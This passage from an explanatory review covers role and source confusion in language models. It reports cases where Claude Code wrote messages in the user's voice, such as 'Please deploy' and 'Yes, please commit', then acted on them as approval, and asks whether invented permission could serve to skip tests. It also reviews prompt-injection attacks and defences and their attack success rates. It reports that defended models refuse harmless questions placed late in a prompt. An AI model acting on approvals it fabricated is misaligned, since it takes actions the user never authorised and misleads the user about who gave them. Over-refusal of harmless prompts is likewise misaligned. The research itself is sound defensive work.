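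Ollama, the program Ranjan and colleagues used to run the models, might still have cut the beginning of some conversations. They left the maximum context length at the default, which is about 4,000, 32,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on the graphics card's memory, according to Ollama's *Context length*. If a conversation is too long, Ollama drops the oldest messages without a visible warning, as FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation* explains, and the word pairs would be among the first content dropped.

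This probably did not happen in the runs without feedback. A pair and the model's reply take perhaps 50 tokens, so 20 pairs, their test questions and the instructions should fit even within the smallest default. Feedback added several sentences to each turn, which could have pushed the longer runs past 4,000 tokens on a small card. Llama 3.3's results without feedback also show that at least one model could use the list.

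In most of these runs, then, a memory failure would have to be a retrieval failure. Psychologists also count retrieval failures in people as memory failures, but a person in such an experiment cannot look back at the list.

### How far the human comparison goes

Ranjan and colleagues took their word pairs from an earlier human study and compared their results with *Monitoring what is real*, which used a very similar task. The 45 participants in *Monitoring what is real* studied blocks of 24 familiar pairs, such as "Bacon and Eggs", and supplied the second word when it was missing. At test, they saw or heard the first word and said whether they had perceived the second word, imagined it, or never encountered the pair.

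Like the models, people mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse. But they recognised 90% of the imagined pairs as old and only 83% of the perceived ones, so weaker overall memory for the imagined words does not explain their mistakes. They had more trouble identifying imagined words when the perceived words came through headphones than when they appeared on a screen, presumably because words people say to themselves resemble words they hear. The source-monitoring framework predicts this pattern if people judge where a word came from by the qualities of their memory of it.

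In people, a closely related word comes to mind easily, so they are more likely to believe that someone else supplied it. The models showed no comparable sign of using such qualities, and they judged sources slightly better when the pairs were more closely related. They also did not consistently favour "external". Most of them leaned towards "internal" in the first experiment, which suggests that their preference depended on how the question was set up.

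Ranjan and colleagues describe the comparison with people as qualitative because the studies differ in design and number of trials. They conclude that the models did worse than people after the full list. This conclusion may not hold for newer models, since all six date from 2024 or 2025 and Llama 3.3 differed from the rest.

### Reasoning that software deleted

The memory view is stronger when the record is gone, as happened through a fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so in later turns Claude can see why it made an edit or used a tool. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a change released on 26 March 2026 was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug caused the software to clear it on every later turn as well, keeping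 only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the reasoning for the current task was also lost.

Claude kept working, but in Anthropic's words "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing". Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The bug affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April after searching for the cause for more than a week.

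It also affected ordinary work. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post about Anthropic's account, Willison (2026) estimated that he spends more time prompting in sessions he has left for an hour or more than in recent ones.

The bug had deleted Claude's reasons from the context, so better attention could not have restored them. The edits and tool calls were still there with their tags, so Claude could see that it had made a change, but not always why. The case shows that deleting part of the context produces something very like forgetting. It is weaker evidence about source confusion, and Anthropic does not report whether Claude attributed its own decisions to the user. Two other changes also reduced Claude Code's quality that spring, so not every complaint came from this bug.

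### Summaries that mix observation with inference

Agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, often fill their context before they finish. Their software then has a model replace the older messages with a summary. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 prompts that agent systems use for this and found that 21 ask for decisions or next steps. The resulting summary mixes tool results with the summarising model's conclusions, and the agent can't tell them apart.

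Min and Chen examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote using the prompt from OpenClaw, a widely used agent system. An automatic judge checked whether each entry had a source in the tool results or the previous summary.

| Section of the summary | Entries without a source |
|---|---|
| exact identifiers | 3.4% |
| constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| decisions | 21.0% |
| open tasks | 67.7% |
| pending user requests | 86.1% |
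| all entries | 17.9% |

These shares are upper limits because the judge was strict. It also did not accept the user's original prompt as a source, so an entry that correctly repeated the user's request could count as unsourced. The 86.1% for pending requests therefore doesn't mean that most of them were made up.

In one failed task, the user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded this as a plan to send the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including some the friend had not asked for. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the agent was carrying out a particular summary entry. No tool result supported 22 of those entries, and a tool result contradicted another three.

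Each summary contained about four unsupported decisions or tasks, so successful runs presumably followed unsupported entries as well. The failure counts alone therefore can't show how much harm these entries do. But when Min and Chen removed entries the judge found unsupported, the share of tasks agents solved in all three attempts rose by between 2.1% and 8.9%, depending on the model and the set of tasks. This suggests the entries caused some of the failures.

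The software never compressed the user's original prompt, so the agent that sent too many titles could still read the request. But it had lost the earlier tool results and any sign that the plan was the summarising model's own interpretation.

### Notes that assert what nobody said

A note can also fail to show whether the user said something or the model assumed it. Miao, Zhu and Jiang studied this in *Provenance Loss and Repair in Multilingual Compaction* (2026), using English messages that models translated into notes in other languages. If a customer called Taylor Lin writes "I was exhausted", a model writing the note in Spanish has to choose between "agotado" for a man and "agotada" for a woman, unless it includes both. It may write "agotada" because Taylor gave the pronouns "she/her" or because it guessed, and the word is the same in both cases.

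Miao and colleagues wrote 300 pairs of messages that differed only in whether the customer stated one detail: someone's gender, whether a sibling was older or younger, or which side of the family a grandparent was on. Five models translated the messages, then answered questions about them with or without the original messages.

The models recovered 90% of the stated details from the original messages but only 34% from the notes alone. They made few false claims in these answers because they could choose "not stated", and they often treated the Spanish ending as mere grammar. When they had to write an email handing the case to a colleague, 93% of the personal details they asserted from the original messages matched something the customer had stated, but only 62% did when they worked from the notes.

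Some of the missing 56 points came from the readers' caution. When told to treat a single form such as "agotada" as a stated fact, Gemma-4-31B recovered 80% of the stated details from the same notes, up from 24%. However, the share of its claims that were correct fell from 99% to 73%. The notes contained many of the facts, but mixed with guesses that looked the same. If two different messages lead to the same note, no reader can tell from the note which one the customer sent.

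When models instead wrote both forms for anything the customer had not stated, and read the notes by the same rule, Gemma-4-31B recovered 85% of the stated details, and almost all of its claims were correct. The earlier losses therefore came largely from how the notes recorded the source.

Assistants also store notes to use in later conversations. In their closest test of this, Miao and colleagues had software search a collection that included notes from customers' earlier, closed cases. The models recovered 33% of the stated details when the search used the booking number and the sender's name, and 27% when it used only the name and email address. These figures are close to the 34% recovered without a search, so most of the loss happened when the model wrote the note and the software discarded the original. Recall fell to 13% when a model summarised again, condensing the message and its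 note into two sentences.

### Knowledge learned without a source

The same problem arises in a model's weights. Pre-training does not attach a document's name to each fact the model learns. A model can learn a source when the text states it, as many documents do when they name the author of *Hamlet*. But if someone asks a model where it learned that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, it has no record to consult and can only name a plausible source.

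This argument rests on how training works rather than on a measured rate of misattribution. That rate would be hard to measure because a common fact appears in many documents, and no single one has to be the source.

Like models, people keep no source tag for general knowledge, such as the fact that unicorns are fictional, so they have to infer where they learned it. When asked, they think of the kind of book it probably was.

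## The case that it is a failure of reading, weighting, acting or labelling

A person who reads the minutes of a meeting and credits the treasurer's remark to the chair has misread the page. It would be odd to call this forgetting, because the treasurer's name is right beside the remark. The case against the memory view is that a chat model is usually in the same position. As long as the transcript is in its context, the model has access to both the words and their role tag at every token it computes. Any mistake must therefore come from how the model used this information or from the tag itself, rather than from forgetting.

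This changes which human experiments make a fair comparison. Ranjan and colleagues compared models with people who had studied word pairs and could not look back at them. On the opposing view, the people should have had the list in front of them. The puzzle would then be why the models, which could check the list, still got the source wrong more than 40% of the time on average.

The argument does not apply to text that software has deleted or replaced with a summary. Proponents of the argument can accept that losing the record is a kind of forgetting.

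### Available but out of reach

Defenders of the memory view can reply that people can fail to recall things that are still in their memory. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, called information "available" if it is still stored and "accessible" if the person can retrieve it at that moment. They played recorded word lists to 929 Toronto-area high-school students. The name of a category came before each word or group of words in it, as in "weapons: bomb, cannon", and the students had to remember the words but not the category names. Half the students then wrote down the words they could recall on blank lines, while the other half did so with the category names in front of them.

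On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, giving students the category names during recall raised the number of words they remembered by 126%, from about 16 to about 36. Both groups had learned the list in the same way, so the students without the names must have stored many words they couldn't recall. Guessing explains little of the difference. On one of the lists where the names helped least, students who had them wrote down an average of 3.1 more words and got 1.7 more right. Lucky guesses would have accounted for only about 0.16 of those additional correct words.

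Koriat (2000) gives an everyday example, in which someone can't produce an acquaintance's name but recalls it later or recognises it among several others.

Models can have a similar gap. Ye and colleagues report that many models, when writing an answer, deny having reasoned beforehand, even though the reasoning is in their context and shapes the answer. They suspect that training never rewards these models for mentioning it. The denial isn't inevitable, since some Claude models and DeepSeek v4 can quote their reasoning in full. But the denials show that a model can have text in its context, and even use it, without being able to report it, so an intact transcript is not enough to refute the memory view.

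To show that a particular error is a retrieval failure, though, researchers would have to keep everything the same until the test and then improve the cue, as Tulving and Pearlstone did. With a model, they could ask "Who said that?" about one copy of a conversation and "Which role tag comes before that message?" about another. If the second question produced better answers, the source was available all along. They would have to check that the model had become better at telling the sources apart and had not just switched its preferred answer, as happened with feedback in the word-pair experiments.

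Researchers can test identical copies of a language model, an advantage psychologists don't have with people. Tulving and Pearlstone gave a second test, this time showing the category names to the students who hadn't seen them on the first. These students recalled more words than before, but never as many as those who had seen the names from the start. Tulving and Pearlstone drew no further conclusions, because the first test might have changed what the students had in memory.

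The distinction is also less useful for models than for people. Psychologists have to infer that a memory is available by finding that a better cue brings it back, whereas anyone with a copy of the context can check whether the tag is there. The open question is why the model didn't access the tag. An answer would be something like "the role information in the header did not reach the tokens where the model made its judgement", which also describes a reading failure. For a model, looking back at an earlier turn and remembering it are the same operation, so the two sides disagree mostly about terminology on this kind of error.

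The disagreement is substantive when retrieval isn't the problem. Better access to the tag won't help if the model retrieves it but gives more weight to the style of the text, or if the tag was wrong to begin with.

### Where attribution can fail

| Failure | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Labelling: the software gives the text the wrong tag | The input to the model has the words under a role that did not produce them |
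| Reading: the model represents the wrong role | The tag is right, but the model also gets the source wrong on neutral text, and a new probe can't recover the tag |
| Weighting: the model represents the role, but other cues outweigh it | The model gets neutral text right and goes wrong only when the style conflicts with the tag, which a probe can still recover |
| Acting: the model judges the source correctly but acts otherwise | The model names the right role for a message and still obeys it as if it came from someone else |
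| Writing: the model writes text that sounds like a user and then reads it as the user's | The words are in the model's own output, and the model later treats them as the user's |

In the log-odds model, the tag term is close to zero in a reading failure, while in a weighting failure it is larger but still smaller than the content term. A high "user" score from Ye and colleagues' role probes is consistent with both failures, so distinguishing them requires a probe trained on text whose style conflicts with its tag.

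Asking the model about the source isn't enough to prove an acting failure. Researchers would also need a measurement from the moment of the action.

A writing failure always involves another mistake. Software should tag the model's own words as the assistant's. If the model later attributes them to the user, either it misread the tag or gave it too little weight, or the software attached the wrong tag.

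### Claude Code gives itself permission

In January 2026, the programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code to run a preview of an article he was writing and list its five worst typos or errors. Claude found five. Dwyer (2026) reports in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* that Claude then produced the message "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." and published the draft with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude answered, "Ha, no that was your message!"

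In another session, Claude failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again for the missing routes. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, writing "That's enough, thanks!" and adding, in the first person, that Dwyer would check those routes manually on Skyscanner.

In April, Dwyer's *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026) added cases from other people. One Reddit user saw Claude write "Tear down the H100 too", an instruction to shut down an expensive graphics processor, and then attribute it to the user. A programmer called nathell had a transcript in which Claude wrote "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own reply as the user's approval.

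Dwyer believed the fault was in the harness, the program around the model that assembles its context, runs its tools and displays the results. He thought the harness was labelling Claude's internal reasoning as messages from the user, and that this was why Claude so confidently attributed that reasoning to him. If he was right, Claude read its tags correctly and the failure was in the labelling.

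Claude's confidence is weak evidence for this, because a model that judged by style would be just as confident. The wording is evidence against it. Mislabelled reasoning would still read like reasoning, which is usually about the user and the task. But "Please deploy" is addressed to the assistant, and a promise to check Skyscanner by hand makes sense only from the user.

Dwyer himself became less sure. After his article reached the top of Hacker News, he added that people had reported similar behaviour with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. A bug in Claude Code can't explain those reports, although each product could have its own bug.

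### The view that the model wrote the user's line

The rival explanation is that Claude wrote what the user was likely to say next. In pre-training, a model learns to continue all sides of a conversation. A chat model normally stops at the end of its turn because it learned in post-training to produce a closing marker there. If it carries on after asking "is this enough to work with?", a reply from the user is a very likely continuation. Ye and colleagues describe this as a known pattern in which Claude writes text that sounds like a user's command and then treats it as a real instruction in later turns. They classify it as role confusion without an attacker.

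In a forum post, Edward James Young described the same behaviour when Claude Code was checking on training runs in a loop by itself. Between checks, it would write messages starting with "Human:". Some of these told it to change how it monitored the runs, and it then made the change. He saw this with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. "Human:" opened the user's turn in an older prompt format that Anthropic has since replaced, so Claude may well have learned to associate it with users.

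Someone who replied to Young described a case from March. Claude had asked whether to commit some changes. When a notice arrived that a background agent had finished, Claude wrote "Yes, please commit." The user stopped it and said they hadn't typed that. Claude agreed that the message wasn't theirs and dropped it. This looks better than its answer to Dwyer, who had only asked, but it doesn't show that Claude had found the right tag, because the user had just told it the answer.

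Models can also imitate users quite well. An online guide called *Claude Code* summarises an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which models had to tell real user turns in Claude Code sessions from imitations written by models. Opus 4.6 scored 0.69 and Mythos Preview 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Mythos Preview also wrote the more convincing imitations, with realistic typos and terse, unexplained commands. A model that went only by content could easily mistake such an imitation for a real user message, even if it had written the imitation itself.

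Another person replying to Young worried that such messages might be self-serving. If a model inclined to skip a test invents a user who allows it, the model no longer has to choose between obeying and cheating. The known cases can't settle this. Dwyer points out that people may notice the behaviour only when Claude permits itself something harmful, and in the flight search Claude told itself to stop.

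### Faults in the software

The software may still be at fault, because the "user" role in Claude Code contains much more than what people type. In sg4tech's *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026), a programmer examined 88 stored Claude Code threads with 17,305 events in that role. About 87% of those events were not plausibly typed by a person, and were mostly tool results and text inserted by Claude Code. This is one person's history, and the stored files aren't necessarily what the model sees. But if the model's input is similar, it can infer little from a "user" tag about whether a person wrote the text.

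Another code editor, Cursor, had a software fault and a model fault in the same session. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, a customer running Claude Opus 4.7 reported messages he had never sent, including one that chose option B from a list Claude had offered. A staff member confirmed two bugs. The first was that Cursor's software added "Your previous response was interrupted. Continue from where you left off." even after complete replies. The second was that the model repeated the markers Cursor puts around users' messages, so parts of its output looked like a real message from the customer. Both bugs looked the same to the customer. Cursor later made the first much less common, but the second remained unsolved.

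Anthropic has apparently not published an explanation of Dwyer's cases. The closest it has come is an entry in the Claude Code release notes about a bug fixed in June 2026. The bug caused the software to treat messages from scheduled tasks and outside programs as keyboard input. In auto mode, where Claude can carry out many actions without asking, such a message could approve a pending action. This was a labelling failure of the general kind Dwyer suspected, but it did not involve the model's reasoning, and nothing connects it to his sessions.

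In July, Anthropic changed the notices that Claude receives when a background task finishes. They now state that no human input has occurred, with the aim of "preventing fabricated in-transcript approvals from being acted on". Anthropic didn't say who had fabricated the approvals, but the description fits the March case, in which Claude wrote an approval right after such a notice. That suggests Anthropic had seen Claude fabricate approvals.

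The available evidence best supports a writing failure in Dwyer's two cases, followed by a failure to read the assistant tag or give it enough weight. This evidence is mostly the wording of the messages, along with similar cases elsewhere. Screenshots can't rule out a labelling failure, because a harness may display a message in one role and send it to the model in another.

### What the logs would have to show

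The model's raw output would show whether Claude wrote "Please deploy" and, if so, whether the words appeared in its reasoning, in an ordinary reply, or after a marker that opens a user's turn. If the words weren't in the output, the software added them. Claude Code can now log the text of the model's replies, according to an Anthropic release note, though operators may have to turn this on.

The next request to the model would show which role the software gave those words. If they were in a user message, the labelling was wrong, even if Claude had written them. Dwyer's original theory also requires that the words appeared in Claude's reasoning before they appeared in a user message. If they were in an assistant message, Claude Code had labelled them correctly. But Anthropic's servers then have to turn the request into tokens, and only Anthropic could check that step.

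The request containing Dwyer's question also matters, because the deployment and the denial may have had different causes. Deployment normally follows "Please deploy" in a transcript, so Claude could have deployed without judging who was speaking. When Dwyer asked, Claude answered "That was your message", explicitly naming the wrong source. That is evidence against a pure acting failure, but it doesn't prove what Claude represented when it deployed.

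This second request would also show how much of the conversation was left. Dwyer says the problem seems to occur when a conversation approaches the maximum context length. Claude may use its tags less reliably in a long context, or the software may have started cutting the conversation. Young's informal checks suggest that Claude Code drops reasoning from earlier turns even with newer models, although Anthropic says it is normally kept. He relied partly on Claude's own answers and doesn't consider the checks rigorous. If he is right, Claude could not recognise that an instruction came from its earlier reasoning, because it would have no record of that reasoning.

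If the tags were correct and complete, nobody could tell from the logs whether Claude had failed to read them or had read them but given them too little weight. Someone would have to rerun the saved conversation with one change, such as replacing "Please deploy" with a neutral sentence in the same assistant message, and ask Claude who wrote it. If Claude now claimed the sentence as its own, it could read the tag, and the style of the original sentence had outweighed it. If Claude still attributed the sentence to the user, it was probably not reading the tag. They would need to repeat the test many times because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

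### Different failures, different repairs

Many people who read Dwyer's reports told him not to give Claude so much access. He replied that this wasn't the point. He was right about the diagnosis, because less access reduces the damage from every kind of failure without correcting any of them.

Fixing a labelling failure requires a change in the software, and sometimes a new label. An older page from Anthropic explains that its programming interface had no system role for messages within a conversation, so developers who wanted to add an instruction halfway through had to put it in a user message or change the system prompt at the start. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes a newer option, which is to add a message with a system tag at that point. Every program that handles the message has to accept the new label. When Claude Code began to send such messages, they caused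 an error in vLLM, a program for running models on one's own servers, because vLLM allowed only "user" and "assistant" there. Syraxius proposed a fix in *Normalize Claude Code system messages*.

Correct labels don't help if the model doesn't use them. To fix a reading failure, developers need a way to get the role to the words it applies to. To fix a weighting failure, they need to train the model on text whose style conflicts with its tag and penalize it for following the style. If the model identifies the source correctly but still follows instructions it shouldn't, they have to train it on which sources have authority. A longer context and better notes are the natural fixes for a memory failure, but they would solve none of these problems, and notes can make them worse if they leave out who said what.

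For a writing failure, developers can train the model to stop at the end of its turn, or have the software halt it when it produces "Human:". The software check would have caught the messages Young saw, but not "Please deploy", which had no marker.

The software can also check who approved an action instead of relying on the model's account. *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026), a commentary on the release notes from May to July, describes several changes of this kind. A message passed on from another session no longer carries the user's permission, and a message from one agent to another can assign work but doesn't count as human approval. The same words can therefore have different effects depending on how they arrived. This protects the user even if the model misattributes the approval, provided that the software has recorded the message's origin correctly, which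 it failed to do before the June fix. The model can still conclude that the user approved and tell them so.

A repair can also improve a model's behaviour without correcting the underlying failure. In late 2025, the kind of fake reasoning that worked on gpt-oss-20b also worked on many other models. Ye and colleagues write that the leading closed models now mostly resist it, but seemingly because they have learned to be suspicious of their own reasoning, with thoughts such as "this doesn't sound like my thinking". Such a model is still judging by style, so it may accept a better imitation or reject reasoning that really is its own.

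## Whether stronger tags end the reliance on style

If models can use role tags but give them too little weight, a stronger tag should help with any text, including kinds absent from their training. But if they have only learned to recognise certain patterns, a stronger tag should make little difference once the patterns change. In the log-odds model, a stronger tag means a larger t, so the content has to favour the wrong role more heavily to outweigh the tag.

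Ye and colleagues similarly distinguish perceiving a role from memorising attacks. They think current defences mostly depend on memorisation, partly because skilled human attackers routinely succeed against models that score nearly perfectly on standard tests.

### Training without attacks

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), who are not the team that studied prefills, tried to tell these explanations apart in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. They first trained GPT-3.5 on examples modelled on Wallace and colleagues' instruction hierarchy. They then tested it with a system message that included an instruction to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice. They put an instruction to ignore this restriction in either the user message or the system message.

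Before the training, GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the instruction was in the user message and 74% when it was in the system message. Afterwards, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%. A system message that contradicts itself has no clearly right answer, but training that taught the model to read its tags should not have shrunk the difference from 26 points to less than one.

Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks. Each system message set a task, and the user message could be read either as material for the task or as a separate request. If the task was to classify questions as fact, opinion or hypothetical, the right response to "What if humans could live forever?" was "Hypothetical". In the tests, the model instead had to check passwords, and the user messages were attacks collected from two online games, Gandalf and TensorTrust,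 so it couldn't pass by recognising attacks it had seen in training.

The table shows how often the model resisted the attacks. The last three columns are variations on the training.

| Attacks | Before training | After training | Retrained role markers | Gap in position numbers | Swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, first set | 10% | 90% | 93% | 85% | 94% |
| Gandalf, second set | 0% | 86% | 89% | 94% | 94% |
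| TensorTrust, revealing the system message | 4% | 33% | 35% | 62% | 96% |
| TensorTrust, gaining access | 4% | 33% | 32% | 37% | 72% |

The ordinary training helped a lot, but the model had learned to identify the instruction by the type of task, whichever role the task was in. For example, it mistakenly obeyed a user's request to check grammar, which resembled the tasks in its training. The researchers therefore swapped the system and user texts in a separate set of examples, and the model's answers hardly changed.

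They then added training examples with the two texts swapped, so the type of task no longer indicated which text to obey. This raised resistance to 72% or more on all four sets of attacks. As with the source question in Lindsay and Johnson's experiment on people, errors fell without any new information about the source, but the model then learned another shortcut.

The model now treated the text nearest the beginning as the system message. When the researchers put general remarks such as "You are an AI assistant" before the instruction about passwords, accuracy on a simple test fell from 100% to below 50%. The model also lost track of the instruction when they put blank tokens in the same place or changed only the instruction's position numbers. Adding training examples with remarks at the start reduced the problem, but Wang and colleagues argue that patching shortcuts one at a time will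 keep turning up new ones.

### A gap in the position numbers

Their alternative was to strengthen a signal that always goes with the role. A model numbers its tokens in order, and they left a gap in the numbering between the system message and the user message. If p is a token's ordinary position, its new position is

p′ = p for a system token, and p′ = p + d for a user token.

Llama models use the difference between two tokens' position numbers whenever they compute attention. The gap leaves these differences unchanged within a message but adds d to the difference between any user token and any system token. The signal therefore reaches every word of the message at every layer, whereas an ordinary tag appears only at the message's edge. The software sets the position numbers, so changing the writing style can't change them.

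Wang and colleagues chose a gap of 512 for Llama and 256 for a Gemma model. In Llama, the gap raised resistance to attempts to reveal the system message from 33% to 62%. Resistance to attempts to gain access rose from 33% to 37%, which could be chance, since each figure comes from 500 attacks. In Gemma, resistance rose from 70% to 92% for the first kind of attack and from 37% to 50% for the second. Retraining the existing role markers had much less effect in both models. The gap also reduced the models' dependence on the start of the text more than extra training examples did. Llama's accuracy on ordinary password checks was only slightly lower with the gap, at 96% to 97%, than without it, at 98%.

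The stronger signal helped with attacks unlike anything in the training data, which supports the view that models under-use their tags. But the swapped examples helped Llama more than the gap did, even though they added no signal. Much of the problem was that nothing in the original training data favored using the role over the type of task.

### Defences that react to surface patterns

Training on attacks can also create shortcuts. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026; not the team that ran the self-index experiments) studied two defences that combine explicit tags with examples of attacks in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*. StruQ reserves special markers for instructions and data, and trains the model on examples with planted instructions. SecAlign adds preference training that favours responses that ignore the planted instruction.

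The researchers put two harmless questions in one prompt and counted how often the model refused each. These are the results for general-knowledge questions:

| Model | Refused the first question | Refused the second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
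| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where planted instructions tend to come late in the prompt. A model can then learn to reject whatever comes late, even if it is harmless. When they put five questions in one prompt, Mistral with StruQ was less likely to answer each question than the one before it.

With StruQ, Llama-3 refused 12.4% of harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks and 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts. Without a defence, it refused 7.1% and 2.2%, so the defence explains only part of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. Mistral with SecAlign refused none of the prompts containing such words.

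The effect was larger in filters, which are separate programs that check a prompt before the model sees it. ProtectAIv2 rejected 53.9% of the prompts with suspicious words, and 23.8% after the researchers removed those words. LakeraGuard's rate fell only from 58.5% to 47.7%, so it must have been reacting mostly to something else in the prompts.

Li and colleagues attribute a third problem, lower accuracy on academic questions, to topics missing from the defence training. But they had no matched set of questions on topics the training did cover, so the training may instead have damaged the models' general ability. The defended models also gave much shorter answers.

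### Writing the role into every token

The position gap uses a number the model already has. Other researchers have added a separate role signal. In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary markers are too sparse, because only a few tokens contain the role and their influence probably fades over a long text. Their method gives each role its own learned list of numbers and adds it to the embedding of every token in that role:

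x<sub>m</sub> = E<sub>token</sub>[word m] + E<sub>role</sub>[role of word m].

"Draft" then has a different representation in a user turn than in a tool result, even before the first attention layer. With four roles and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, this adds only 16,384 parameters to a model with billions.

Wu and colleagues report that the role embeddings raised average resistance to attacks by up to 15.75% on one benchmark and 18.68% on another. Scores for following ordinary instructions stayed the same or improved by up to 4.1%. The researchers tested only single exchanges.

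Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings instead. They distinguish only instructions from data. An instruction token keeps its embedding e, while a data token gets Re, where R turns each pair of numbers by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a).

The two versions of a word have the same length and are at right angles, because a(−b) + b(a) = 0. The rotation adds no parameters and preserves the angle between any two data words. The distance between the two versions is √2 times the length of the embedding e, so the signal is stronger for words with larger embeddings. An added role vector has the same size for every word, so it is smaller relative to a large embedding.

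### The same words as instruction and as data

Zverev and colleagues trained six models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, again without attacks. Their main test used an unrelated instruction, which they put in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. The separation score is

S = (cases where the model follows it only as an instruction) / (all cases where the model follows it as an instruction).

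This comes close to testing the tag directly against style, because the text always sounds like an instruction and only its role changes. Models with rotation scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than models with ordinary markers and a written explanation of which part was which. Rotation left the models about as useful, except that Mistral 7B followed instructions less often on one of the two measures.

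A further experiment showed that the rotation itself affected behaviour. When the researchers used unrotated embeddings for only the words of the planted instruction, the model followed it almost twice as often. The wording and position were the same, so the model must have been using the role signal.

The effect on attacks was less even. On average across the six models, planted instructions succeeded less often on all four benchmarks:

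| Benchmark | Ordinary markers | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, first set | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, second set | 45% | 36% |

On the second StruQ set, almost all of the improvement came from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. In the other four models, the average attack success rate was about 50% with ordinary markers and 49% with rotation. For attacks in which the user tries to override the system message, the success rate fell by 8.6 and 9.4 points on two benchmarks but hardly changed on two others.

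Zverev and colleagues also tested role embeddings like those of Wu and colleagues and found no consistent improvement over ordinary markers. Their tests with a linear classifier suggest that the signal from role embeddings faded as the model processed the text. At the first layer, the classifier could separate instructions from data perfectly with both role embeddings and rotation. In later layers, its accuracy with role embeddings fell to about the level of a model with ordinary markers, while its accuracy with rotation remained higher.

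Another of their measurements is harder to interpret. They trained a classifier to detect whether Llama 3.1 8B represents a word as part of an instruction. It classified 39% of the words in planted instructions as instruction words with ordinary markers, and 15% with rotation. But in the classifier's training examples for the rotated model, the instructions had ordinary embeddings and the other text had rotated ones. The classifier could have learned to detect the rotation, and if it did, the lower figure would be weak evidence of how the model represents the words.

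### Repeating the signal at every layer

If a role signal fades, one remedy is to add it again. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, give each layer its own set of role vectors. If x<sub>ij</sub> is the representation of token i at layer j, and k<sub>i</sub> is the token's role, then

x′<sub>ij</sub> = x<sub>ij</sub> + S<sub>j</sub>[k<sub>i</sub>].

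They also add a vector after the last layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers and three roles, the vectors add 33 × 3 × 4,096 parameters, or about 0.4 million, which is 0.005% of the model.

They trained three models on planted instructions and compared three signals of where text came from: markers, role embeddings at the input, and role vectors at every layer. Because the training examples were the same, differences between the results should come from the signal. Simple attacks couldn't show such differences, because they succeeded less than 4% of the time even against models without a defence. With any of the signals, they succeeded at most 1% of the time, including kinds of attack that were not in the training.

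The researchers therefore also used a program with full access to the model, which searches for a string of tokens that makes the attack succeed. The success rates were:

| Model and training | Markers | Role embeddings at the input | Role vectors at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, supervised | 38% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 88% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 77% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
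| Llama-3.2-3B, preference | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, preference | 32% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference | 13% | 4% | 2.8% |

Without any defence, the attack succeeded 77.5% of the time against the smallest model and 99.5% against the other two. Repeating the signal gave the lowest attack success rate in every row, and the next best signal's rate was between 1.4 and about 9 times as high. Role embeddings at the input did worse than markers in the smallest model, so writing the role into every token isn't always enough.

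This is good evidence that a stronger signal makes models harder to attack, but weaker evidence about style. Strings found by such a search often look like gibberish, so they may not work by sounding like a user. The separation test is more relevant to style, and models with the layer-by-layer signal also scored highest on it among models with the same training.

The loss in performance was usually small. Llama-3.1-8B with supervised training scored 4.2% lower on a measure of answer quality, and some models trained this way became less likely to follow legitimate instructions in the separation test. Kariyappa and Suh note that their method offers no guarantee against better attacks and that they didn't test longer conversations.

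In Qwen, the role vectors at first gave poor protection, which the researchers attribute to the model's much larger activation values. Protection improved when they made the starting vectors five times as large, as one would expect if the effects of tag and content add together and the original tag was too weak.

### Limiting attention by source

A newer design changes attention as well. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, distinguish four sources: the operator's instructions, the assistant's earlier words, the user's input and outside content. They add a role embedding at the input and multiply it by a learned factor, which can grow if later processing would otherwise dilute the signal. They also add a term to the score that determines how much attention token i gives to token j:

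score<sub>ij</sub> = q<sub>i</sub> · k<sub>j</sub> / √d + b(r<sub>i</sub>, r<sub>j</sub>).

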